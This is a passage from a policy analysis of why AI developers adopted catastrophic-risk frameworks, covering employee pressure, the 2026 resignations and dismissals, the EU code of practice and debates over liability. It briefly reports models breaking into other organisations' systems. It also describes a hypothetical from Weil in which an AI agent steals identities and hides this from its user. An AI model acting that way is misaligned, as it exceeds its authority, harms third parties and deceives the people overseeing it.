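Developers also need a good reputation among the people they want to hire. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and many of them fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. They can refuse to join a company that ignores the danger, leave for a rival, or warn the public, and some can write the company's safety policy themselves. Bereaved families and writers whose books a developer copied lack this leverage.

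The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave or stay and complain, and managers take complaints more seriously when they think the complainers might leave. But the people who care most are often the first to go, and managers then hear fewer complaints.

### Why the pressure favoured catastrophic risk

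People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely than others to spend their careers building it, and the same expectation makes many of them afraid. They would be among the victims of a catastrophe, while few AI researchers have as much to fear from a biased hiring tool. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "I would burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a slightly better chance of survival, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

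Employees and researchers have a reason to stay quiet about copyright. A researcher who demands that her employer license every book it trains on may slow her own work and lower the value of her shares, whereas a catastrophic-risk framework has little effect on either until a model nears a threshold.

Some employees objected to their companies' use of copyrighted work. Ed Newton-Rex left the image-generation company Stability AI in November 2023 because he did not think training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use. Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI, left in August 2024 and later told The New York Times that he thought the company was breaking copyright law. Neither departure seems to have changed a developer's position. Each man left on his own, whereas researchers worried about catastrophe had like-minded colleagues, nonprofits that would hire them and, from 2021, a frontier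 developer founded by people who shared their concern.

### Google's ethics researchers

Employees had won written rules on present harms before. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles, one of which was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

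The next big conflict went worse for the staff. In late 2020, managers told Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She and her co-authors had warned that such models absorb prejudice from web text, use a lot of energy and produce fluent writing that can mislead readers. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said they had ignored relevant work. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, though she says it fired her.

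Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google later changed how it reviewed research and promised to double its AI ethics staff, but it did not reinstate either woman.

Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. When developers began writing frameworks that autumn, specialists in present harms had recently lost influence at two of the largest companies, which makes it less surprising that the frameworks left out bias. But these specialists were skilled and hard to replace, and thousands of colleagues supported them, so being hard to replace was not enough to protect anyone whose findings were unwelcome.

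### Who wrote the first frameworks

The people who developed the idea of a framework had moved between developers and evaluation groups. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes left OpenAI. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where Barnes led the team that became METR. In May 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide how to train and release them. Christiano co-wrote the paper with Jack Clark of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, among others. Anthropic published the first framework four months later.

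Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues, partly because they wanted to handle safety differently. After that, researchers at OpenAI who worried about safety could move to a competitor and still do frontier work, so OpenAI had more reason to reassure its staff. At Anthropic, the worried researchers ran the company. Nobody had to pressure them to adopt a framework, and the influence of staff there is hard to separate from the founders' own beliefs.

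In October 2023, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, and promised a policy. The board dismissed Sam Altman about three weeks later, so his dismissal cannot have prompted the framework. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November. Dafoe, one of three leaders who announced Google DeepMind's framework in 2024, had earlier founded GovAI, a research centre whose work includes catastrophic risk.

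The choice of authors helps explain what the frameworks leave out. Specialists in weapons and misalignment wrote about the dangers they had studied, while colleagues on other teams wrote the usage policies. But authorship is weaker evidence of pressure from employees, because a company that hires someone to write a safety policy presumably wants one.

### Departures and open letters in 2024

Most of the public protests came after OpenAI and Anthropic published their frameworks. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike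 joined Anthropic later that month.

Altman soon announced a Safety and Security Committee under his own leadership (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*), but he had left it by September. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, only two of the committee's original members, the chief scientist and the head of security, still held the same or similar roles when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. This is close to what Hirschman described, since the critics' departures deprived OpenAI of talent but also left fewer critics inside to object.

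Kokotajlo had resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He later told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk. If he was right, safety researchers were competing with other employees for management's attention and were losing.

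On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside experts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers gave few details of what they had seen. The signers' concerns extended beyond catastrophe, and their list of risks began with the entrenchment of existing inequalities.

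In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Whatever influence employees had over voluntary policies, they did not persuade OpenAI, Google or Meta to drop their opposition to this binding law, and Newsom vetoed it.

California's next law, SB 53, gave some of them legal protection. It bars large developers from retaliating when employees who work on critical safety risks report a catastrophic danger to state or federal officials, or to managers able to act on it. An employee who reports biased software has to rely on older whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected violations.

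Employees do not always use their leverage to push for caution. They used it most forcefully in November 2023, when OpenAI employees' threat to resign helped bring Altman back to the company. Three directors whom Fortune described as focused on the safety of advanced AI then lost their seats. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, and the company's collapse would have ruined the sale.

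Former employees have sometimes had more success through public officials. Fortune reported that in 2025 nine of them joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring. The two officials later won concessions. Margaret Mitchell also signed the request, so the researchers who study bias and those who fear catastrophe are not entirely separate groups.

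### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers asked only for the means to slow AI down, although ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described this as a request for a slowdown itself.

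The statement is poor evidence of pressure on management, because so many managers signed it. They included Amodei, four other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The statement was also addressed to the government, so a company could support it without promising to do anything.

The criticism became more pointed on September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

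Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

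OpenAI's leaders had made similar statements. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic前研究员离职警告* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed. A few hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

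Employees have less to persuade executives of if the executives already share their fear, but the two groups can still disagree about what to give up in response. Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an end to the AI race. He also had more leverage than most critics because he trained models instead of studying their safety, and a company that loses people who train models falls behind.

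The warnings seem to have had some effect. Nolan attributes the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern among staff, though both companies were also investigating models that had broken into other organisations' systems. Altman and Musk accepted Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies, and on 12 September Altman publicly promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

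Staff may not keep this leverage. AI workers told CNN, in comments relayed by Slashdot, that they expect to lose bargaining power as models do more of the research. If they are right, any commitment that depends on the threat of resignations will weaken just as AI begins to improve itself, a danger that most frameworks cover.

### The October dismissals

About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Like the people who devised the first frameworks, all three had moved between organisations. Korbak came from Anthropic, Balesni from the evaluation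 group Apollo Research, and Wang from the UK AI Security Institute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

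On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking a story about Astra to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

| Researcher | Apparent complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules during the investigation |
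| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | The company gave it to her for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
| Balesni | Not stated; he had shared material with people at other companies | He had removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and believed senior leaders supported the work |

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something that OpenAI had forbidden him to share. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well, but they described it in enough detail for OpenAI to contradict them, and OpenAI has answered only in general terms. SB 53 may not help Korbak, because it does not protect warnings made to private evaluators such as METR.

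In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, and that he had removed the sensitive parts first. OpenAI denied that the security concerns he had raised led to his departure.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals showed its remaining staff that working closely with an outside evaluator could end badly. OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If OpenAI had kept its commitments mainly for fear of losing safety researchers, it would probably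 have been more reluctant to dismiss three at once, or at least to do so without a public explanation.

### Whether the pressure came first

Most of the protest on the public record came after the frameworks were published. Leike complained that OpenAI had not provided the computing power it promised, a commitment separate from its framework, and in October the three researchers demanded that Altman honour a pledge less than a month old. Once a company publishes a commitment, its employees can hold it to a definite standard, and outsiders can use the same text, as the eight states suing OpenAI have done.

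But employees usually complain in private before they complain in public, so the order of the public events may be misleading. The researchers who developed the idea of a framework already worked at the companies, or had recently left, when the first frameworks appeared. The evidence suggests that employees and researchers had influence more through hiring and drafting than through threats to resign. There is also stronger evidence that they shaped what the frameworks cover than that they caused executives to adopt them.

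Recruiters' notes and exit interviews from 2020 to 2023 would show whether candidates turned down jobs over safety, and whether executives heard about it. The drafting history of each framework would show who proposed the thresholds, which ones managers softened, and whether anyone from the teams working on bias or user safety could comment. For the October dismissals, the most useful evidence would be OpenAI's investigation file, the rules on outside evaluators in force that summer, and records of how it treated employees who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.

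## What differences among developers reveal

Most of the records that would show why executives adopted frameworks are private, but much of what the companies did is public. They published their frameworks at different times, promised different things and disagreed about laws. Each of the five explanations predicts which companies should have gone furthest.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Who publishes first | Who binds itself most tightly | Who supports binding frontier laws | Who resists liability |
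|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Companies whose founders feared catastrophe before they had products | The same companies, even as the cost rises | The same companies, even when a law costs them money | Believers, but only against claims they think mistaken or ruinous |
| Low cost | Companies whose models are far from the thresholds | Nobody for long, because companies loosen their texts as models improve | Companies that already do what the law requires | Companies facing the largest damages |
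| Forestalling regulation | Companies with the most to lose from new laws | Companies that expect a law soon | Nobody, except to replace a stricter law | Every company, above all while legislators are still writing the rules |
| Reputation | Companies that sell to cautious businesses and governments | Companies whose promises outsiders can check | Companies that expect the law to be popular | Companies that can do it quietly, through trade groups or settlements |
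| Staff pressure | Companies whose safety researchers could easily leave | Companies where those researchers have most leverage | Companies whose staff campaign for the law | Any company, because staff rarely object |

The order in which developers published their frameworks does not show whether belief, reputation or staff pressure motivated them. Anthropic published first, but all three explanations predict this, because its founders feared catastrophe, it had business customers and it employed many safety researchers.

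The order in which developers published their frameworks is some evidence against the idea that they did so to forestall regulation. Google, Microsoft and Meta published later than Anthropic and OpenAI, even though in 2023 they had far larger businesses for new laws to disrupt. They may have trusted their lobbyists to protect them, but then they had little need for frameworks.

### The EU code of practice

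A better comparison would have every company answer the same question at the same time. That nearly happened in July 2025, when the European Union's AI Act was about to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts had written a code of practice that companies could follow to show they complied with the Act, and a company could sign some of its three chapters and refuse others.

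Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the law behind it either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must prove compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that signs can withdraw at any time.

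The main promises, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), are these:

- Safety and security: the company writes a framework with measurable levels of risk, goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and reports serious incidents. It gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. This chapter concerns only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.
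- Copyright: the company's web crawlers do not bypass paywalls, avoid sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and obey machine-readable opt-outs. The company also takes steps to stop its models from producing infringing text, and handles complaints from owners.
- Transparency: the company documents each model, including the sources of its training data and any steps against bias, for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model.

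As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

The companies that signed the full EU AI Code of Practice were not equally enthusiastic. Anthropic said the code's mandatory frameworks built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and did not discuss copyright. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, but also asked the EU to consider how its rules affect the supply of training data. Google complained the most, warning in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold Europe back. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would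 probably sign but still had to read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025).

xAI said that it "supports AI safety" but that the copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach", as quoted by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It called other requirements in the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Jackson (2025), in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, reports that he also cited a petition by large businesses to pause the law.

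### What the signatures are worth

xAI's choice comes close to a controlled comparison. The same company, reading the same document, accepted rules on catastrophic risk and rejected rules on copying. Its signature on the safety chapter is some evidence of belief, because its own framework had lacked conditions for halting development, and the chapter allows a company to proceed only when the risk is acceptable. But xAI makes that judgement itself in the first instance, and the Act would have imposed safety duties on its most advanced models anyway.

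Resistance to copyright claims does not seem to have decided whether companies accepted the copyright chapter, since the other signatories resisted such claims too and still accepted it. OpenAI's policy chief had criticised Europe's opt-out rule four months before the company agreed to sign. But the chapter does not make companies pay for training. European law already lets them mine text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. By signing, they accepted a convenient way to show that they followed a rule that already bound them, and they conceded nothing about fair use in the United States.

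Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed to document their data sources, although their coalition, AI Progress, had asked the US government to block compulsory disclosure of datasets. They may have accepted documentation because it goes to a regulator and to business customers, which makes it much less useful to an author who wants to sue than a public list of books would be.

Meta's refusal is harder to interpret because Meta rejected the whole code. One reason may be that it releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once other people have copies, so some of the code's safety measures suit closed models better. But the French developer Mistral AI, which also releases open weights, signed the whole code. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Act's exemption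 for open models does not cover systemic risk, so releasing the weights would not have freed Meta's most advanced models from the safety duties.

Meta has also become less open. By October 2026 it had released the weights of a small model but kept its first Muse flagship closed, and it had not said what it would do with the more capable Muse Wonder (Constantin 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If open weights were the main obstacle, Meta should have found the code easier to accept by then.

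On 29 September 2026, Meta did accept a promise with no legal force, joining Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). By contrast, Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that companies that break the EU's rules face fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover. Meta's two decisions are more consistent with a preference for commitments that demand little and forestall regulation than with belief in catastrophic risk. But Meta does not accept every voluntary measure. In June it was the only major US developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review, according to a New York Times report cited in Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026).

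Companies that signed the code still face scrutiny. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers that August. Signing could therefore demand more of companies than it appeared to in 2025, and a company's decision to stay in the code after a burdensome investigation would reveal more than its decision to join.

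### Six developers compared

The table covers the companies' own positions, except where it names Elon Musk or a coalition. A company marked "Not established" may have taken a position in a case or on a bill that the comparison leaves out.

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 (draft) |
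| EU code | All chapters | All chapters | All chapters | None | All chapters | Safety only |
| Binding frontier laws | Supported SB 53 and SB 315 | Opposed SB 1047; supported SB 315 | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047; praised SB 53 after it passed | No public position found | Musk backed SB 1047; no company position found |
| Discrimination law (Colorado) | No lobbying entry found | No lobbying entry found | Sought amendments | Sought amendments | Sought amendments | Sued |
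| Fair use | Defends training in court | Defends training in court | Defends training through AI Progress | Defends training in court | Defends training in court | US position not established; objects to EU copyright terms |
| Chatbot liability | Backed liability for harm to children | Contests families' claims; backed a law with limited family lawsuits | Contested a family's claim, then settled | Opposed a child-safety bill | Not established | Not established |
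| Federal preemption | Only with a rigorous federal law | Asked in 2025 for relief from state frontier laws | Reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium | Reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium | Reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium | No public position found |

Some cells hide disagreements among sources. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records no public stance by OpenAI on SB 53, while other sources count OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom as opposition. General calls for regulation are even harder to classify. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements from all of these companies except xAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

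The table also leaves out trade groups, and including them would make some companies look more hostile to regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association was leading the industry's case for a single national rulebook in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) links Google DeepMind to the association. When Google opposed SB 1047 in its own name, it objected that state oversight could fragment regulation.

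### Agreement on copyright and division on frontier laws

All five companies with an established US position on fair use defend it. They disagree much more about frontier laws and preemption. This pattern fits a copyright position driven by commercial interest, since every company copied protected works and would owe money if it lost.

Anthropic and Meta both downloaded pirated books and defended their training as fair use, although Anthropic's founders feared an AI catastrophe and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg dismissed such fears. Belief in catastrophic risk therefore cannot explain why the two companies treated authors the same way.

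The five companies' agreement that training is fair use could still reflect sincere beliefs about copyright law that each formed separately. If each had an even chance of reaching that conclusion independently, all five would reach it only about 3 percent of the time. But the five are not a random sample. A company that thought it needed a licence for every book would have trained on less text and might never have reached the frontier. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect which companies reached the frontier rather than dishonest legal reasoning.

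The division among developers over frontier laws leaves more room for belief as an explanation, but the laws that passed are a weak test of it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that modest state laws resembling industry practice passed while the most demanding proposals failed. A developer could support the modest laws at little extra cost, so the low-cost explanation also predicts that support.

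Anthropic has favored stricter rules more consistently than its rivals. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, it also split from those two companies over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, whereas Illinois requires an audit only once a year.

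If Anthropic also took the stricter side in Massachusetts, its position there is better evidence of belief than its support for SB 53. Its first two risk reports came out six months apart, so the Massachusetts schedule would probably require more than Anthropic already does. But it has already arranged outside reviews, and the rule might be more expensive for rivals that have not, so its interest and its founders' beliefs still favor the same position.

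Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe was not enough by itself to make a company support a law to prevent one. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047.

### What else could explain the splits

The developers' consumer products explain their split over chatbots better than their beliefs do. In the Illinois dispute, Anthropic, which excludes minors, supported liability for harm to children. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have risked much more by doing the same, because they offer chatbots to enormous numbers of people, including teenagers.

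Pending lawsuits help explain why companies rarely concede anything. If a defendant publicly accepts a duty to pay authors or families, plaintiffs in the next case may quote the statement. But lawsuits partly result from what companies have already done. Anthropic faced a piracy claim because it downloaded pirated books, so the claim cannot explain why it downloaded them.

Google, Meta and Microsoft's older businesses may explain their entries in the Colorado and preemption rows. All three already had large lobbying operations, and many of their products could fall under state rules on automated decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI were much younger and had only recently begun to build lobbying teams, so their absence from the Colorado register in 2024 may be due more to a shortage of lobbyists than to approval of the law. This explanation doesn't fit xAI, a young company that fought Colorado's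 act more aggressively than any of the others.

Comparing six companies cannot separate these causes, because there are five main explanations and at least four rivals, counting open weights. Many of the causes also occur together. Anthropic has founders who feared catastrophe, staff with similar fears, many business customers and no underage users, and any of these could make strict safety laws more attractive to it. The six companies are also not independent of one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic.

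Changes within one company are somewhat more informative, because its founders and main business often stay the same. Sam Altman had expressed fear of AI long before OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and he still led the company when it endorsed SB 315 two years later, so his fear does not explain the change. The bills' terms explain it better, since SB 315 dropped damages for catastrophes, but lawsuits, public pressure and the Hugging Face break-in may also have contributed.

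Meta could provide a similar test. If it keeps its best models closed and still refuses to sign the EU's safety chapter, open weights will be a poor explanation for its refusal. If it signs that chapter but still rejects the one on copyright, it will have made the same distinction as xAI.

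## Whether the combination is principled or inconsistent

Whether a developer can justify volunteering a catastrophic-risk framework while contesting liability for present harms depends on whether the two positions are consistent, whether some principle supports both, and whether the developer acts on that principle when it costs money. The developer's motives would not settle the question even if they were clear, just as a defendant's wish to avoid prison does not show that her claim of innocence is false.

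Volunteering catastrophic-risk frameworks does not contradict contesting liability for present harms, but the reasons a company gives for the two positions might conflict. A company would contradict itself, for example, if it told legislators that product liability law already protects chatbot users and told a judge that this law does not apply to chatbots.

### The case for a principle

A defender of the developers could build a principle from four premises:

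- Nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe afterwards, and only developers can see one coming, so developers must act in advance.
- Civil rights, copyright and tort law already cover present harms.
- The people and companies that use AI often control the harmful decision, so they should answer for it.
- Fifty sets of state rules cost a great deal.

The premise about catastrophe is sound as far as compensation goes, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, uses this reasoning for OpenAI when he asks for a federal testing body that prevents harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". But courts also make careless people pay for a child's death, which money can't undo, partly so that others take more care. Developers also aren't the only ones who can foresee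 a catastrophe. Lehane wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models because its experts have access to classified systems. If he is right, the premise supports government testing at least as much as a framework that a company writes and grades itself.

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) argues that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. ACT, a trade group, has outlined the federal, state and city laws that it says already govern AI. The premise about existing law also has some support outside the industry. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, suggests that existing product liability law may cover injured users, though the group also sided with OpenAI on fair use.

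There are gaps, however, and the law professor Gabriel Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to close one of them. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities and hides what it is doing, so even a careful user would not notice or prevent the theft. The victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have stopped it, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

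Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, describes a different gap. Most laws require a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, but a worker may be harmed by many small automated decisions about rankings, shifts and monitoring, none of them clearly illegal. Disparate-impact law can cover some of these patterns, if somebody notices them.

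Google makes an exception for children. It wants federal law to require chatbots to pause and show crisis resources when a user raises self-harm, and to ban reward features that encourage unhealthy use. These requests suggest that existing law is not enough. The white paper has no section on discrimination, although it calls for human oversight of critical employment decisions.

Control is a fair basis for dividing responsibility. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) proposes that whoever has the most control over a step should bear any liability for it, and that developers should not be liable for misuse by customers or end users. This works well when a landlord uses a general chatbot to rank tenants, but less well for ChatGPT, which OpenAI provides directly to users. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier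 and MacCarthy, 2026) calls the distinction between developers and deployers a loophole, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, though the ruling can be appealed.

The fault may lie in the tool even when a customer makes the decision. The draft behind Colorado's replacement law would have held a developer liable for discriminatory outcomes if the deployer used the tool as designed, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* explains.

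The premise about control is also hard to reconcile with the frameworks. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon controls that decision completely, yet developers wrote the frameworks largely to prevent such misuse. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. A developer could reply that it accepts a duty to prevent misuse but not a duty to pay for the resulting harm. That position is coherent, but it makes user control a reason to limit damages, not to oppose duties of care.

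The burden of many state laws depends on what they regulate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* warns that companies could face fifty safety standards and fifty reporting agencies. OpenAI told Governor Newsom in 2025 that state rules might slow AI the way California's environmental review law had slowed housing. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), EPIC (2026) replies that more than 80 percent of state AI bills failed and that most covered only limited uses. But legislators introduced over 1,200 bills in 2025, so that failure rate could still leave as many as 240 new laws.

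Differing state rules are a bigger problem for training a model than for hiring, where employers already deal with them. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) makes roughly this distinction. It wants Congress to override state laws on the design, training and validation of models, but to leave states their general consumer protection laws and let the FTC and the federal employment discrimination agency pursue demonstrated harms. On this reasoning, the argument about the cost of differing rules is strongest against state laws on catastrophic risk, several of which OpenAI and Anthropic have supported. It has little force against ordinary injury suits and none against copyright claims, which rest on federal law. OpenAI's position partly reflects this difference, since Lehane warns of a patchwork of state laws on frontier safety but wants states to keep experimenting with youth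 protection.

A narrower principle passes these tests. Governments should impose duties in advance for harms that nobody could pay for, courts should apply existing law to other harms, and legislators should fill the gaps. A developer that believes this may contest any claim it thinks mistaken. But it should want the advance duties to be binding, and should let people learn enough to use existing law. AI Progress, a coalition of developers, acted against the second condition when it asked the government to block compulsory disclosure of training data.

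### The charge of inconsistency

Developers claim to be good at foreseeing the worst misuse of their models, yet they deny they could have foreseen injuries to particular people. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a novice could use a model to make a biological weapon, but in the suit over the Florida shooting it argues it could not have known what a user was planning.

The usual reply is that predicting a kind of harm differs from predicting one person's act, just as an insurer knows that some drivers will crash without knowing which ones. This is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI should have warned someone about a particular user, but a weaker one to a complaint about a chatbot's design, because courts in negligence cases generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. A company with so many users can foresee that some will be suicidal.

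After the Raines sued, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has often criticised injury lawsuits, published *For All Issues So Triable* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He observed that researchers had better methods for measuring bioweapon risk than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. He also noted that the EU's AI Act, Colorado's act and California's frontier bills did not mention sycophancy, a central issue in the Raine case, so developers were not alone in overlooking it. But developers chose to focus so much of their testing on weapons that they cannot use ignorance of other dangers as an excuse for long.

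The other charge is that developers point to existing law when legislators propose new rules, then contest that law in court. These positions are often consistent. For example, a developer can agree that tort law covers chatbots while denying that its chatbot caused a death. Similarly, a developer that claims fair use is relying on a provision of copyright law.

Other defences would place the harm outside existing law. If judges accept that a chatbot is not a product, that its output is protected speech, or that Section 230 bars the claim, injured users lose much of the protection that was supposed to make new laws unnecessary.

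Google comes closest to this inconsistency. It was a defendant in the Garcia case, where the defence relied on the first two of these arguments. Five months after agreeing to settle, Google told federal policymakers that existing law could handle most everyday uses of AI, though its support for new child-safety rules reduces the conflict. The charge fits OpenAI less well. It invoked Section 230 against the Raines, but by 2026 it was endorsing new chatbot legislation. Critics also sometimes pair a trade group's testimony with a member company's court filing, which may show only that the group and the company disagree.

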